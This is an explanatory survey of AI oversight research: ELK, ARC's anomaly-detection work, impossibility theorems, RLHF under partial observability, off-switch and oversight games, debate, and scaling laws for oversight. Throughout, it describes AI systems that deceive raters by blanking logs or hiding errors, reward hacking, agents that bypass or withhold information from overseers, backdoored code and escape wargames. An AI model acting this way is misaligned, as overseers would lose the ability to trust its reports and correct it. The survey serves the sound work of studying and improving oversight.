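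The breaker then imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would then answer earlier than the direct translator and receive a smaller penalty. If that shortcut ever helps during training, training may favour it, and the reporter would then tell the owner that the diamond is safe just before the theft.

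The ELK report gives a counterexample to every proposal it considers, though a few of the counterexamples are shaky. The most promising proposals compare the reporter's answers across many scenes, so a dishonest reporter has to keep all its answers consistent. Honesty might then be the easiest way to score well. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some form of cheating would still be possible, but they call their argument for this far from watertight.

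The ELK report presents the problem as unsolved but does not claim that it is unsolvable. It is optimistic overall, saying "there isn't yet much reason to believe we are stuck". The researchers had begun by looking for any training method that would prefer the direct translator, and several of their ideas now seemed able to handle the simplest version of the problem. The three authors' views differed, but Christiano's own estimates were perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change their whole picture.

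### What scoring answers cannot guarantee

Christiano and colleagues also concluded that developers would probably have to use something besides the reporter's answers, because many different reporters can give the same answers in training. Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, so an honest agent can be wrong. But they show that under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are true.

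Their theorem concerns an evaluator who scores answers by her own best guess. It assumes that she makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, and that the training method does not favor any agent over another that does equally well in training. Training *may* then produce an agent that gives whatever answer she would accept. This rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not establish how often training would produce dishonest agents in practice. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that scores as well as possible in all situations will reproduce them.

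Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers think about the world in terms of the same variables. This assumption removes a mismatch between human and machine concepts, which Christiano and colleagues regarded as a central difficulty, so the theorem shows that the guarantee is unavailable even in an easier version of the problem. The 2026 paper offers no solution.

Other researchers still hope that training will generalise well enough. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between direct translator and human simulator to motivate a new method. During training, developers vary the quality of oversight and tell the model which level applies. At deployment, they ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. Success depends on whether the model generalises correctly to an evaluator that was not part of its training, and the ELK report raised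 doubts about that kind of generalisation.

### From asking the model to explaining it

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 follow-up to the ELK report, returned to the diamond and the cameras but put less weight on asking questions. Normally the predicted video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If developers understood that mechanism, they might notice when a different one produced the same picture, and treat the case as an anomaly. In a summary of its work from this period, ARC describes searching for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later listed most of the ELK report's original approaches as ones ARC was "no longer pursuing".

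In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a neural network will output. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and counting the results. A hospital does much the same when it reads 100 of the agent's orders, finds no faults, and infers that faults are rare. The inference fails if the agent is careful only on orders that look likely to be checked.

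The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to work out a network's behaviour from its parameters. One of its researchers, who does not speak for the whole organisation, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule matters most for rare disasters, which may never appear in a sample of any practical size.

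The results so far are for simple cases. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic type of neural network on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. This holds on average across networks with random parameters. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, and the same researcher says ARC's ideas for finding and using it are still half-baked.

He also explains why inspecting the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code in a practical amount of time, beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, inspecting them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and note each piece of structure as it forms. In effect, the overseer would need a record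 of how the agent developed during training as well as a record of its actions.

The researcher reports that work on detecting anomalies has mostly been deprioritized. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to be able to tell when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". ARC still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda.

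Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every regularity in what a computation does has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. The second, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, so ARC would need an automatic search for explanations too. Today people can measure how often a leading model solves a set of mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

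Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all. The 10% isn't a downward revision of that estimate, because it is about whether a single organisation can make its chosen approach work in time. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup in case they do.

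## What do the impossibility results prove?

Christiano's odds are personal estimates, but other researchers have proved theorems about the limits of oversight. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the agent, the overseer and the evidence. We can see what a theorem rules out by supposing that the overseer has a complete log, an accurate record of everything the agent read, wrote and did, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

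### No checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, is about how programs behave, such as whether they never send patient data to a supplier. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover features of the code itself, such as its length.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume someone has already written a "judge", a program that takes a model's input and output and returns true or false. A verifier would have to decide whether any given model satisfies the judge on every possible input.

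Suppose such a verifier existed. A programmer could then write a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code, produces a forbidden output if the code passes, and behaves well if the code fails. The verifier is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The formal proof relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop on that input.

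The theorem rules out a verifier that accepts any program, always finishes and is always right. Engineers can give up one of those demands, and Melo and colleagues describe several ways to do so:

- *Restrict the class of programs.* A feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L inputs. For 80 bits that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ inputs, so a check that is possible in principle may be hopeless in practice.
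- *Build from proven parts.* Developers can start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. A checker then has to follow a proof, which is a routine task, instead of predicting an arbitrary program.
- *Limit the run.* A counter can stop an agent after a fixed number of steps.
- *Filter the output.* The judge can run alongside the model and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default.

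The filter works without a verdict on the model. A hospital could block every order above $5,000 without understanding how its purchasing agent chooses suppliers. But somebody has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty. A rule that the agent order only what the hospital needs is much harder to program than a $5,000 limit.

Agents make this harder because they run a model in a loop. Each call may stop on schedule while the loop continues indefinitely, and a judge that checks single outputs gives no guarantee about the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. They claim that alignment is decidable for a system that always halts.

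That claim holds only if the number of steps is limited in advance. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program for n steps, and outputs 1 if that program has finished and 0 if it hasn't. It always halts, but anyone who could decide whether it ever outputs 1 could solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on steps avoids this because the program can then read only a limited amount of input, so there are finitely many cases to check.

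*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same area of mathematics, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Undecidability arises for a single system that may run any program for an unlimited time, but not for one that developers stop after a set number of steps, although predicting that system may still take far too much computation. Melo and colleagues conclude instead that developers should build systems whose properties they can prove. They concede that their paper restates established theorems and adds no experiments.

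Rice's theorem limits certification of an agent in advance, but it does not limit audits of past runs. The complete log of a finished run is finite, so if a judge exists that can tell whether an entry breaks the rule, the hospital can apply it to every entry and find out whether the agent broke the rule last month. The log does not show how the agent will handle new inputs.

### When ratings reward a blank log

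Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.6, success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. A rater who reads an open log scores every run correctly, so the average rating is also 4.

Now suppose the agent can leave the log blank, and the rater assumes that a run with a blank log succeeded with probability 0.8. She rates every such run at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Training on her ratings will favour blank logs, although the work is no better. If blanking the log also lowers the run's value by 1 in a way she doesn't notice, the work is worse.

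| Agent's log | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 4 | 4 |
| Blank, rater assumes 80% success | 7 | 4, or 3 if blanking costs 1 |
| Blank, rater assumes failure | −5 | 4, or 3 if blanking costs 1 |

The advantage comes entirely from the rater's belief. It disappears if she assumes a success rate of 60% or less, and if she treats every blank as a failure, blanking becomes a bad choice for the agent.

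Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs, software infers a score from their choices, and training maximises the score. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world, but the rater sees only part of it. She forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value given that belief, more reliably when the difference is large. The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so it rewards the agent for how good its runs look to her.

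Lang and colleagues define two failures, each by comparison with a truly optimal agent:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent looks better, and the rater overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the agent by less on average, but the agent's true performance is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

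The theorem shows that if no agent both looks best to the rater and is truly optimal, the agent that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the rater always sees the same thing in a given state.

The proof uses the fact that the average rating minus the average true value always equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. In the blank-log example with a cost of 1, a failed run is worth −6 but is rated 7, an overestimate of 13 in 40% of runs, or 5.2 on average. A successful run is worth 9 but is rated 7, an underestimate of 2 in 60% of runs, or 1.2 on average. The difference is 4, which matches the average rating of 7 minus the average true value of 3. If an agent looks at least as good as the optimal one but performs worse, the gap between its rating and its true value must be larger than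 the optimal agent's, so its average overestimate must be higher or its average underestimate lower.

Lang and colleagues also simulate an agent that installs software and can discard its error messages. The rater attaches an extra penalty, r, to a hidden failure. When the installation is worth attempting, training favours discarding the messages if the rater thinks the probability that a log without errors hides a failure is below 5 / (5 + r). If r is 5, the agent does better by logging openly only when she thinks such a log is more likely than not to hide a failure. The simulated agents switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

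A more suspicious rater does not always get better behavior. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the agent can add a long confirmation that the rater would prefer not to read. The agent learns to skip the installation if she trusts a silent log, and to add the long confirmation if she distrusts it. She wants the agent to try the installation with normal logging, but standard training does not teach this at either level of trust.

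### Recovering the true objective

Developers could do better by modelling what the rater believes when she sees each log. Lang and colleagues prove that if developers know her beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons, they can infer the true value of every run from her choices, up to a constant that doesn't affect which agent is best and a remainder called the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity contains every change to the rewards that would leave her expected value the same for every log she could see.

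Recovery succeeds exactly when ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}. The matrix Γ turns rewards for single states into values for whole runs, and B turns those values into what the rater expects on seeing each log. The condition means that any change in rewards that alters the value of a run also alters what she expects on seeing at least one log.

The example with the long confirmation meets this condition, but the example with discarded errors does not, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The ratings determine only the average value of the two cases, so the inferred objective could still reward switching off error messages. Lang and colleagues tried the improved method on four variants of these examples in which standard training had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.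 They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the objective.

An ideal rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would not be misled on average. If the agent always blanked its logs, she would assume a 60% chance of success and give a rating of 4. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

In the model, the problem does not arise if the rater reads and understands a complete log. Earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, which Lang and colleagues build on, shows that comparisons between fully observed runs determine which behaviour is best. But "fully observed" covers the state of the world as well as the agent's actions. If the agent could not suppress entries, a log of every command would meet this standard for a software installation but not for the hospital's filters.

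### Agents that share the overseer's aims

In Lang and colleagues' model, training itself pushes the agent to improve how its behaviour appears. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the human's goal, though only the human knows at the start what that goal is. Both see only part of the world. The assistant "interferes" with the human's observations if another action would have given her more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal carries less information than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce it from the other by deleting detail or adding noise.

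They find three reasons why such an assistant might interfere:

- *To tell the human something.* Suppose the purchasing agent can communicate only by choosing which offers the manager sees. It knows that the $9 supplier delivers late, so it hides that offer. If she knows that it hides only unreliable suppliers, the shorter list tells her something the full list would not.
- *To learn what she wants.* If she always picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant can hide some facts so that her choice reveals her preferences.
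- *To prevent mistakes.* If she makes more errors when she has complete information, the assistant may give her an easier decision.

The assistant no longer needs to hide facts to learn the human's preferences if she plays optimally or can state those preferences directly. Emmons and colleagues also prove that the pair always has an optimal way to play without interference, if interference is defined over the assistant's whole policy rather than over single actions. In the hospital example, hiding one offer destroys information on that occasion, but the policy of hiding offers from unreliable suppliers conveys information overall.

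A manager who knows the assistant's policy can still hold calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore use the term "interference" rather than "deception". But an overseer of a trained model rarely knows its policy.

A complete log would give the human all of the assistant's private information, so the assistant would not need to convey any of it by hiding things. The assistant still could not learn from the log what the human wants. The log could also lead her to make more errors if having more to read impairs her judgment.

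### When a loyal agent should not wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its action is good, but the human knows. With the values from the blank-log example, acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the failures. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to defer to the human.

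*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes the assumption that the human knows enough to decide. The human and the AI assistant share one payoff, but each may have information the other lacks. Waiting for the human's decision can then lose value. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI agent knows whether an order is urgent, and the manager knows whether the budget is tight. All four combinations are equally likely, and a cancelled order is worth 0.

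| Value of placing the order | Money available | Budget tight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | +10 | +2 |
| Routine order | +4 | −8 |

If the agent always waits, the manager approves orders when money is available, and these average 7. When the budget is tight, an order would be worth −3 on average, so she cancels it. The overall average is 3.5. If the agent instead places urgent orders at once and waits only with routine ones, urgent orders average 6. The manager then knows that every waiting order is routine and approves it only when money is available, so routine orders average 2. The overall average is 4, the highest possible even for someone who knew all the facts.

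So a loyal agent working for a rational manager does best by bypassing her on urgent orders. If she could see the urgency in a log before she decided, the pair would also earn 4 with an agent that always waits, so deference would not lower their payoff. A one-word message from the agent would work just as well, but the game as described doesn't allow one. A log that she reads the next morning would not change the result.

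A designer can also try to set incentives that make autonomy safe. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses between acting and asking, and a human who chooses between trusting and overseeing. They assume that asking lowers the agent's payoff, and that whenever either side changes its own policy, the change in its payoff equals the change in one shared quantity. They prove that under these conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the human will be no worse off. They treat the conditions as a specification for the designer to meet and do not expect them to hold naturally.

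Exchanging messages takes time, even when a manager and an agent can do so freely. In 2025 Aran Nayebi analysed how much communication people and AI systems need to reach approximate agreement, and proved that the minimum grows with the number of objectives and parties, however rational the parties are. As a simple illustration, if the manager has an independent yes-or-no view on each of 1,000 matters, the agent needs 1,000 bits from her to learn them all. A complete log of the agent's actions would not supply those bits, because they describe her wishes. This kind of result sets a minimum on the communication needed for agreement but does not rule agreement out, and people can reduce that minimum by settling only the most important matters.

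### What a score leaves out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models the agent's training as an incomplete contract. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, but the evaluation scores only K of them (K < N). The agent divides limited effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. Its behaviour follows a mixture of the score and the principal's true priorities, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the score.

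The impossibility results show that AI agents, like the employees economists had studied earlier, put too little effort into the dimensions that nobody scores, and the principal gets less than the best possible result. If a dimension has a true weight w for the principal and a weight r in the evaluation, the agent behaves as though the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is the degree to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's true weights. For an unscored dimension, r is zero and the weight falls to (1 − λ)w. Unscored dimensions therefore lose the most weight relative to their true importance, and effort moves away from them.

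The theorem proves that there is a loss but doesn't prove that it is large. Suppose the hospital that records prices but not suppliers' reliability cares equally about both. Let w and r be 1, the effort budget be 100, and quality be the square root of effort. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80 units of effort into price and 20 into reliability, although the best split is 50 and 50, and the hospital loses about 5% of the achievable value. If λ is 0.1, it loses about 0.14%.

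The proof also assumes that the score gives no weight to the missing dimensions. A single overall score would be enough if it rose and fell with the principal's true total value. Wang and Huang argue that a single score does not avoid the problem, because it compresses all N dimensions into one number. But the practical difficulty is that nobody has a measure that tracks total value, not that there is only one score.

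Each pair of an agent's tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of dimensions to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five dimensions per tool would check 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 10% for 100. Wang and Huang also prove that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation keeps pace with the number of pairs.

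Their model does not support their further claim that the distortion therefore grows without bound. With the same weights and returns as in the hospital example and λ at 0.5, the loss is 5.1% when the evaluation scores half of the dimensions, 3.5% when it scores a tenth, and 0.5% when it scores a hundredth. When very few dimensions are scored, the agent has few places to divert its effort. Falling coverage alone does not prove that an agent with many tools is more dangerous, though it may be for other reasons.

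Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent exploits the gaps in a fixed evaluation until it reaches some capability threshold, above which it would spend some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. A more capable agent could therefore leave the principal worse off. They say they have not proved this. The argument needs an extra assumption, that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents become more capable, and one mathematical step has not been verified in general. Reports that a theorem shows capable agents *will* undermine their evaluators present this conjecture as a proven result.

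As with the clerk's bonus, a complete log helps here only if someone scores what it records. The hospital can use a record of delivery dates to score reliability, which removes the distortion in the two-dimensional example if the weights are right.

### Which limits a log can remove

Rice's theorem rules out a general guarantee about future behaviour, and no log of past behaviour changes that. Engineers avoid this limit by restricting what they build or how long it runs. Nayebi's bound also holds even with a complete log, because part of the missing information is in people's minds.

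The failures that Lang and colleagues describe, and the loyal agent's reason not to wait, come from missing observations that better records could supply. Records would only partly address Emmons and colleagues' results, because a log supplies the assistant's information but not the human's preferences or her ability to judge. Wang and Huang's theorem holds as long as the evaluation leaves something out, so a log can reduce the problem by making more things measurable. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* similarly treats information and objectives as separate sources of misalignment, because a fully transparent system can still pursue the wrong target.

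In the repairable cases, the models assume that the overseer learns the relevant facts about the world and understands them in time to change a rating or a decision. Storing a file doesn't ensure this. The hospital's manager, for example, would have to find out whether the filters fit while she can still cancel the order.

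## Can a weaker overseer judge a stronger agent's work?

A manager who can't tell whether an order was sound may still be able to tell which of two arguments about it is better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this idea to train AI systems. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test.

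"AI Safety via Debate" describes a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather in February. Each debater has to attack its opponent's latest point, and a debater that switches to a new answer loses. The judge therefore follows a single line of argument instead of weighing every relevant consideration.

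### Ten steps through 1,024 orders

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent reports that its last 1,024 orders cost $614,400 in total, but has misstated the price of one. At twenty minutes per record, the manager would need about 341 hours to read them all.

In a debate, a second model disputes the total. The agent must give separate totals for the first 512 orders and the last 512, and the manager checks that they add up to the original total. If the original total is false, at least one of the half totals is false too, and the challenger picks a false one. The agent splits that half into two groups of 256, and so on. After ten choices a single order is left, and the manager compares its claimed price with the invoice. She has done ten additions and read one record. The challenger does the rest of the checking, because it needs the true totals to choose correctly.

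Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting prime numbers. In about 100 steps, a judge who can add and test whether a single number is prime could settle a dispute over how many primes lie below 2^100.

They also prove a general result about polynomial-time judges, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If such a judge can only check answers from a single model, she can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two models debate, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

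The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In the hospital example, an imperfect challenger that picks the false half with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps reaches the false price with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it picks the wrong half even once, every figure in the remaining orders is true, and the agent wins.

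Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each argued for a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could switch digits, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

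### When neither debater can find the flaw

The challenger in the hospital example could add up the invoices, but sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the mistake. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate.

The standard illustration, from cryptography, uses a number that is the product of two different large primes, exactly one of which is below the number's square root. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the range below the square root into 1,024 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these 1,024 claims is false. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The honest debater therefore has to challenge a claim at random, with a 1 in 1,024 chance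 (about 0.1%) of picking the false one.

A judge who trusted the fast test could side with the honest debater here. In other subjects, the honest debater may have only an intuition from many similar cases that a long argument has gone wrong somewhere, and its opponent can claim the same intuition about a long argument that is correct. Accepting arguments in which nobody can find a flaw lets dishonest debaters win with obfuscation, but rejecting them means also rejecting many true conclusions.

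One response is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate that favors the side arguing for the correct answer, even when that side has limited computing time. However, the arguments become long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a debater defending a piece of software under this approach would have to document how and why every part works. The main attraction of the hospital debate, that most of the argument never had to be spelled out, is then lost.

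### An opponent that only has to estimate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the challenger's task. One model, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At each level, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its earlier ones. At the last level, human judgement replaces the estimates.

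In this design, the estimator can express uncertainty about where the flaw is. Suppose that one of 1,024 sub-claims is false and neither model can identify which. The estimator rates the overall claim as false and assigns each sub-claim a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. The prover then picks one sub-claim and challenges its estimate as too low. It gains 1/1,024 if the sub-claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 if it is false. Since the sub-claim is true in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, the dishonest prover gains nothing on average.

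An honest prover has a harder job than in ordinary debate, because an estimator can attack a good argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The prover needs an argument that can withstand this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are mistaken, so ρ is 4.

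For an argument with d levels, the main theorem has two parts:

- *An honest prover can win.* If the prover knows the answer to every sub-claim and its argument is stable, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- *A dishonest prover can't profit.* For every prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computation, that limits the prover's average payoff to its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. The margin shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

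Only the first part needs stability. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the prover loses, so a lack of stability can make the method reject a true claim but not accept a false one.

How much work this saves depends on the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If 1,024 sub-claims are arranged in pairs, and each conclusion needs both members of its pair, then ρ is 2 and there are ten levels. That gives 2^10 = 1,024 debates, which is no better than challenging sub-claims at random. If the sub-claims instead come in groups of four, all true, and each conclusion still stands when any three of its four supports hold, then ρ is still 2 but there are only five levels, so about 32 debates are enough. The method therefore works much better for conclusions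 that rest on overlapping evidence than for long arguments in which every step must hold.

Overlapping evidence may require a much larger estimator, because the proof's upper limit on the estimator's size grows at least eightfold with each sub-claim added to a group. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it builds one with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would still have to find an estimator by training. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each question, and it assumes the human's final judgements are correct.

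The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. The 2026 version corrects it by changing the definition of stability. The authors haven't yet tested the method on language models, but they list what such experiments should include.

### Judges who defer

Experiments on language models have mostly studied simpler arrangements. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones across many tasks. In one arrangement, a stronger model chose an answer and argued for it. In another, an opponent also argued for the other answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that adding the opponent did not consistently improve overall accuracy. With an opponent, judges did better when the stronger model was wrong and worse when it was right.

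Recchia and colleagues ran a similar comparison with human judges. They gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model got three of the four questions right.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. To beat that, an overseer has to overturn more wrong answers than right ones. If she sees 100 answers, 75 of them right, and overturns ten wrong ones and ten right ones, she still scores 75%.

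Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant overall benefit from the arguments. In a later, exploratory analysis, these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong, much as Kenton and colleagues had found with AI judges.

Some participants caught the model's errors. In 72 conversations they answered correctly even though the model's direct answer was wrong, and in 40 of these they had gotten the model to contradict itself, combined its answers to several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would probably fail against a model that deceived people competently or gave false but consistent answers.

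More time and outside sources did not help either. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw a model's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong.

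The results conflict with earlier work by Bowman and colleagues, in which people assisted by a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found a likely explanation. On factual questions, people could answer themselves when they knew the answer and defer to the model when they didn't. This works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

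Both of the newer studies used OpenAI models from 2023, and neither tested a full debate in which two models answer each other's points. They show that giving an overseer both sides of a question, or access to the internet, doesn't by itself make her a better judge than someone who accepts everything.

### Widening the gap in ability

Even a method that works today may fail once the agent is much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had many language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight:

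- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and picks the correct side.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

They then related success in each game to the models' general ability, measured by Elo scores (the system used in chess) from a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. If a game is even for equally able players and general ability carries over fully, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time.

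| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks best here, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. The more encouraging result is that more capable judges did better in the main test, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the auditor. Stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them.

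The percentages come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, however, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors. The models were also only playing roles assigned by a prompt, and the backdoors were often obvious to people.

The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so more stages don't always help. In the even game, one step across 400 points succeeds about 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together. If the game instead favours the overseer so much that she wins half the time against an opponent 400 points above her, two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time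 each, which raises the overall chance from 50% to about 58%. Staged oversight therefore helps only when the overseer already has an advantage. The calculation also assumes that stages succeed or fail independently, but a model that had evaded its own overseer might oversee the next model poorly.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker overseer could also help to train a stronger model without judging its best work. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues studied, developers train a capable model on labels from a weaker one and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. They hope that the capable model already has most of the ability it needs and that the labels only have to show it which task to do.

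Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 purchases and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are random, the student can't predict them, and it may do best by learning the rule behind the other 900. If the errors instead come from always approving orders with a well-formatted specification sheet, the student can learn that habit too. Irving and colleagues had similarly argued that a model trained directly on human answers can correct for unsystematic errors but otherwise can't go beyond its training data.

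An overseer who lacks information tends to make systematic errors, as people do when they label faked scenes of the diamond vault. Weak-to-strong training could still do well on tasks where the overseer is just careless or hurried.

### Limiting an agent that nobody can fully judge

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has the more modest goal of limiting how often an agent's actions lead to bad outcomes, without determining whether each action is good. Its method uses several weak overseers and a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or referring the decision to a person.

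The agent and each overseer, which could be a smaller model or a simple rule, score every action the agent is considering. For each action, the software adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the fallback, multiplies the total by a caution level λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's score. It then carries out the action with the highest remaining score.

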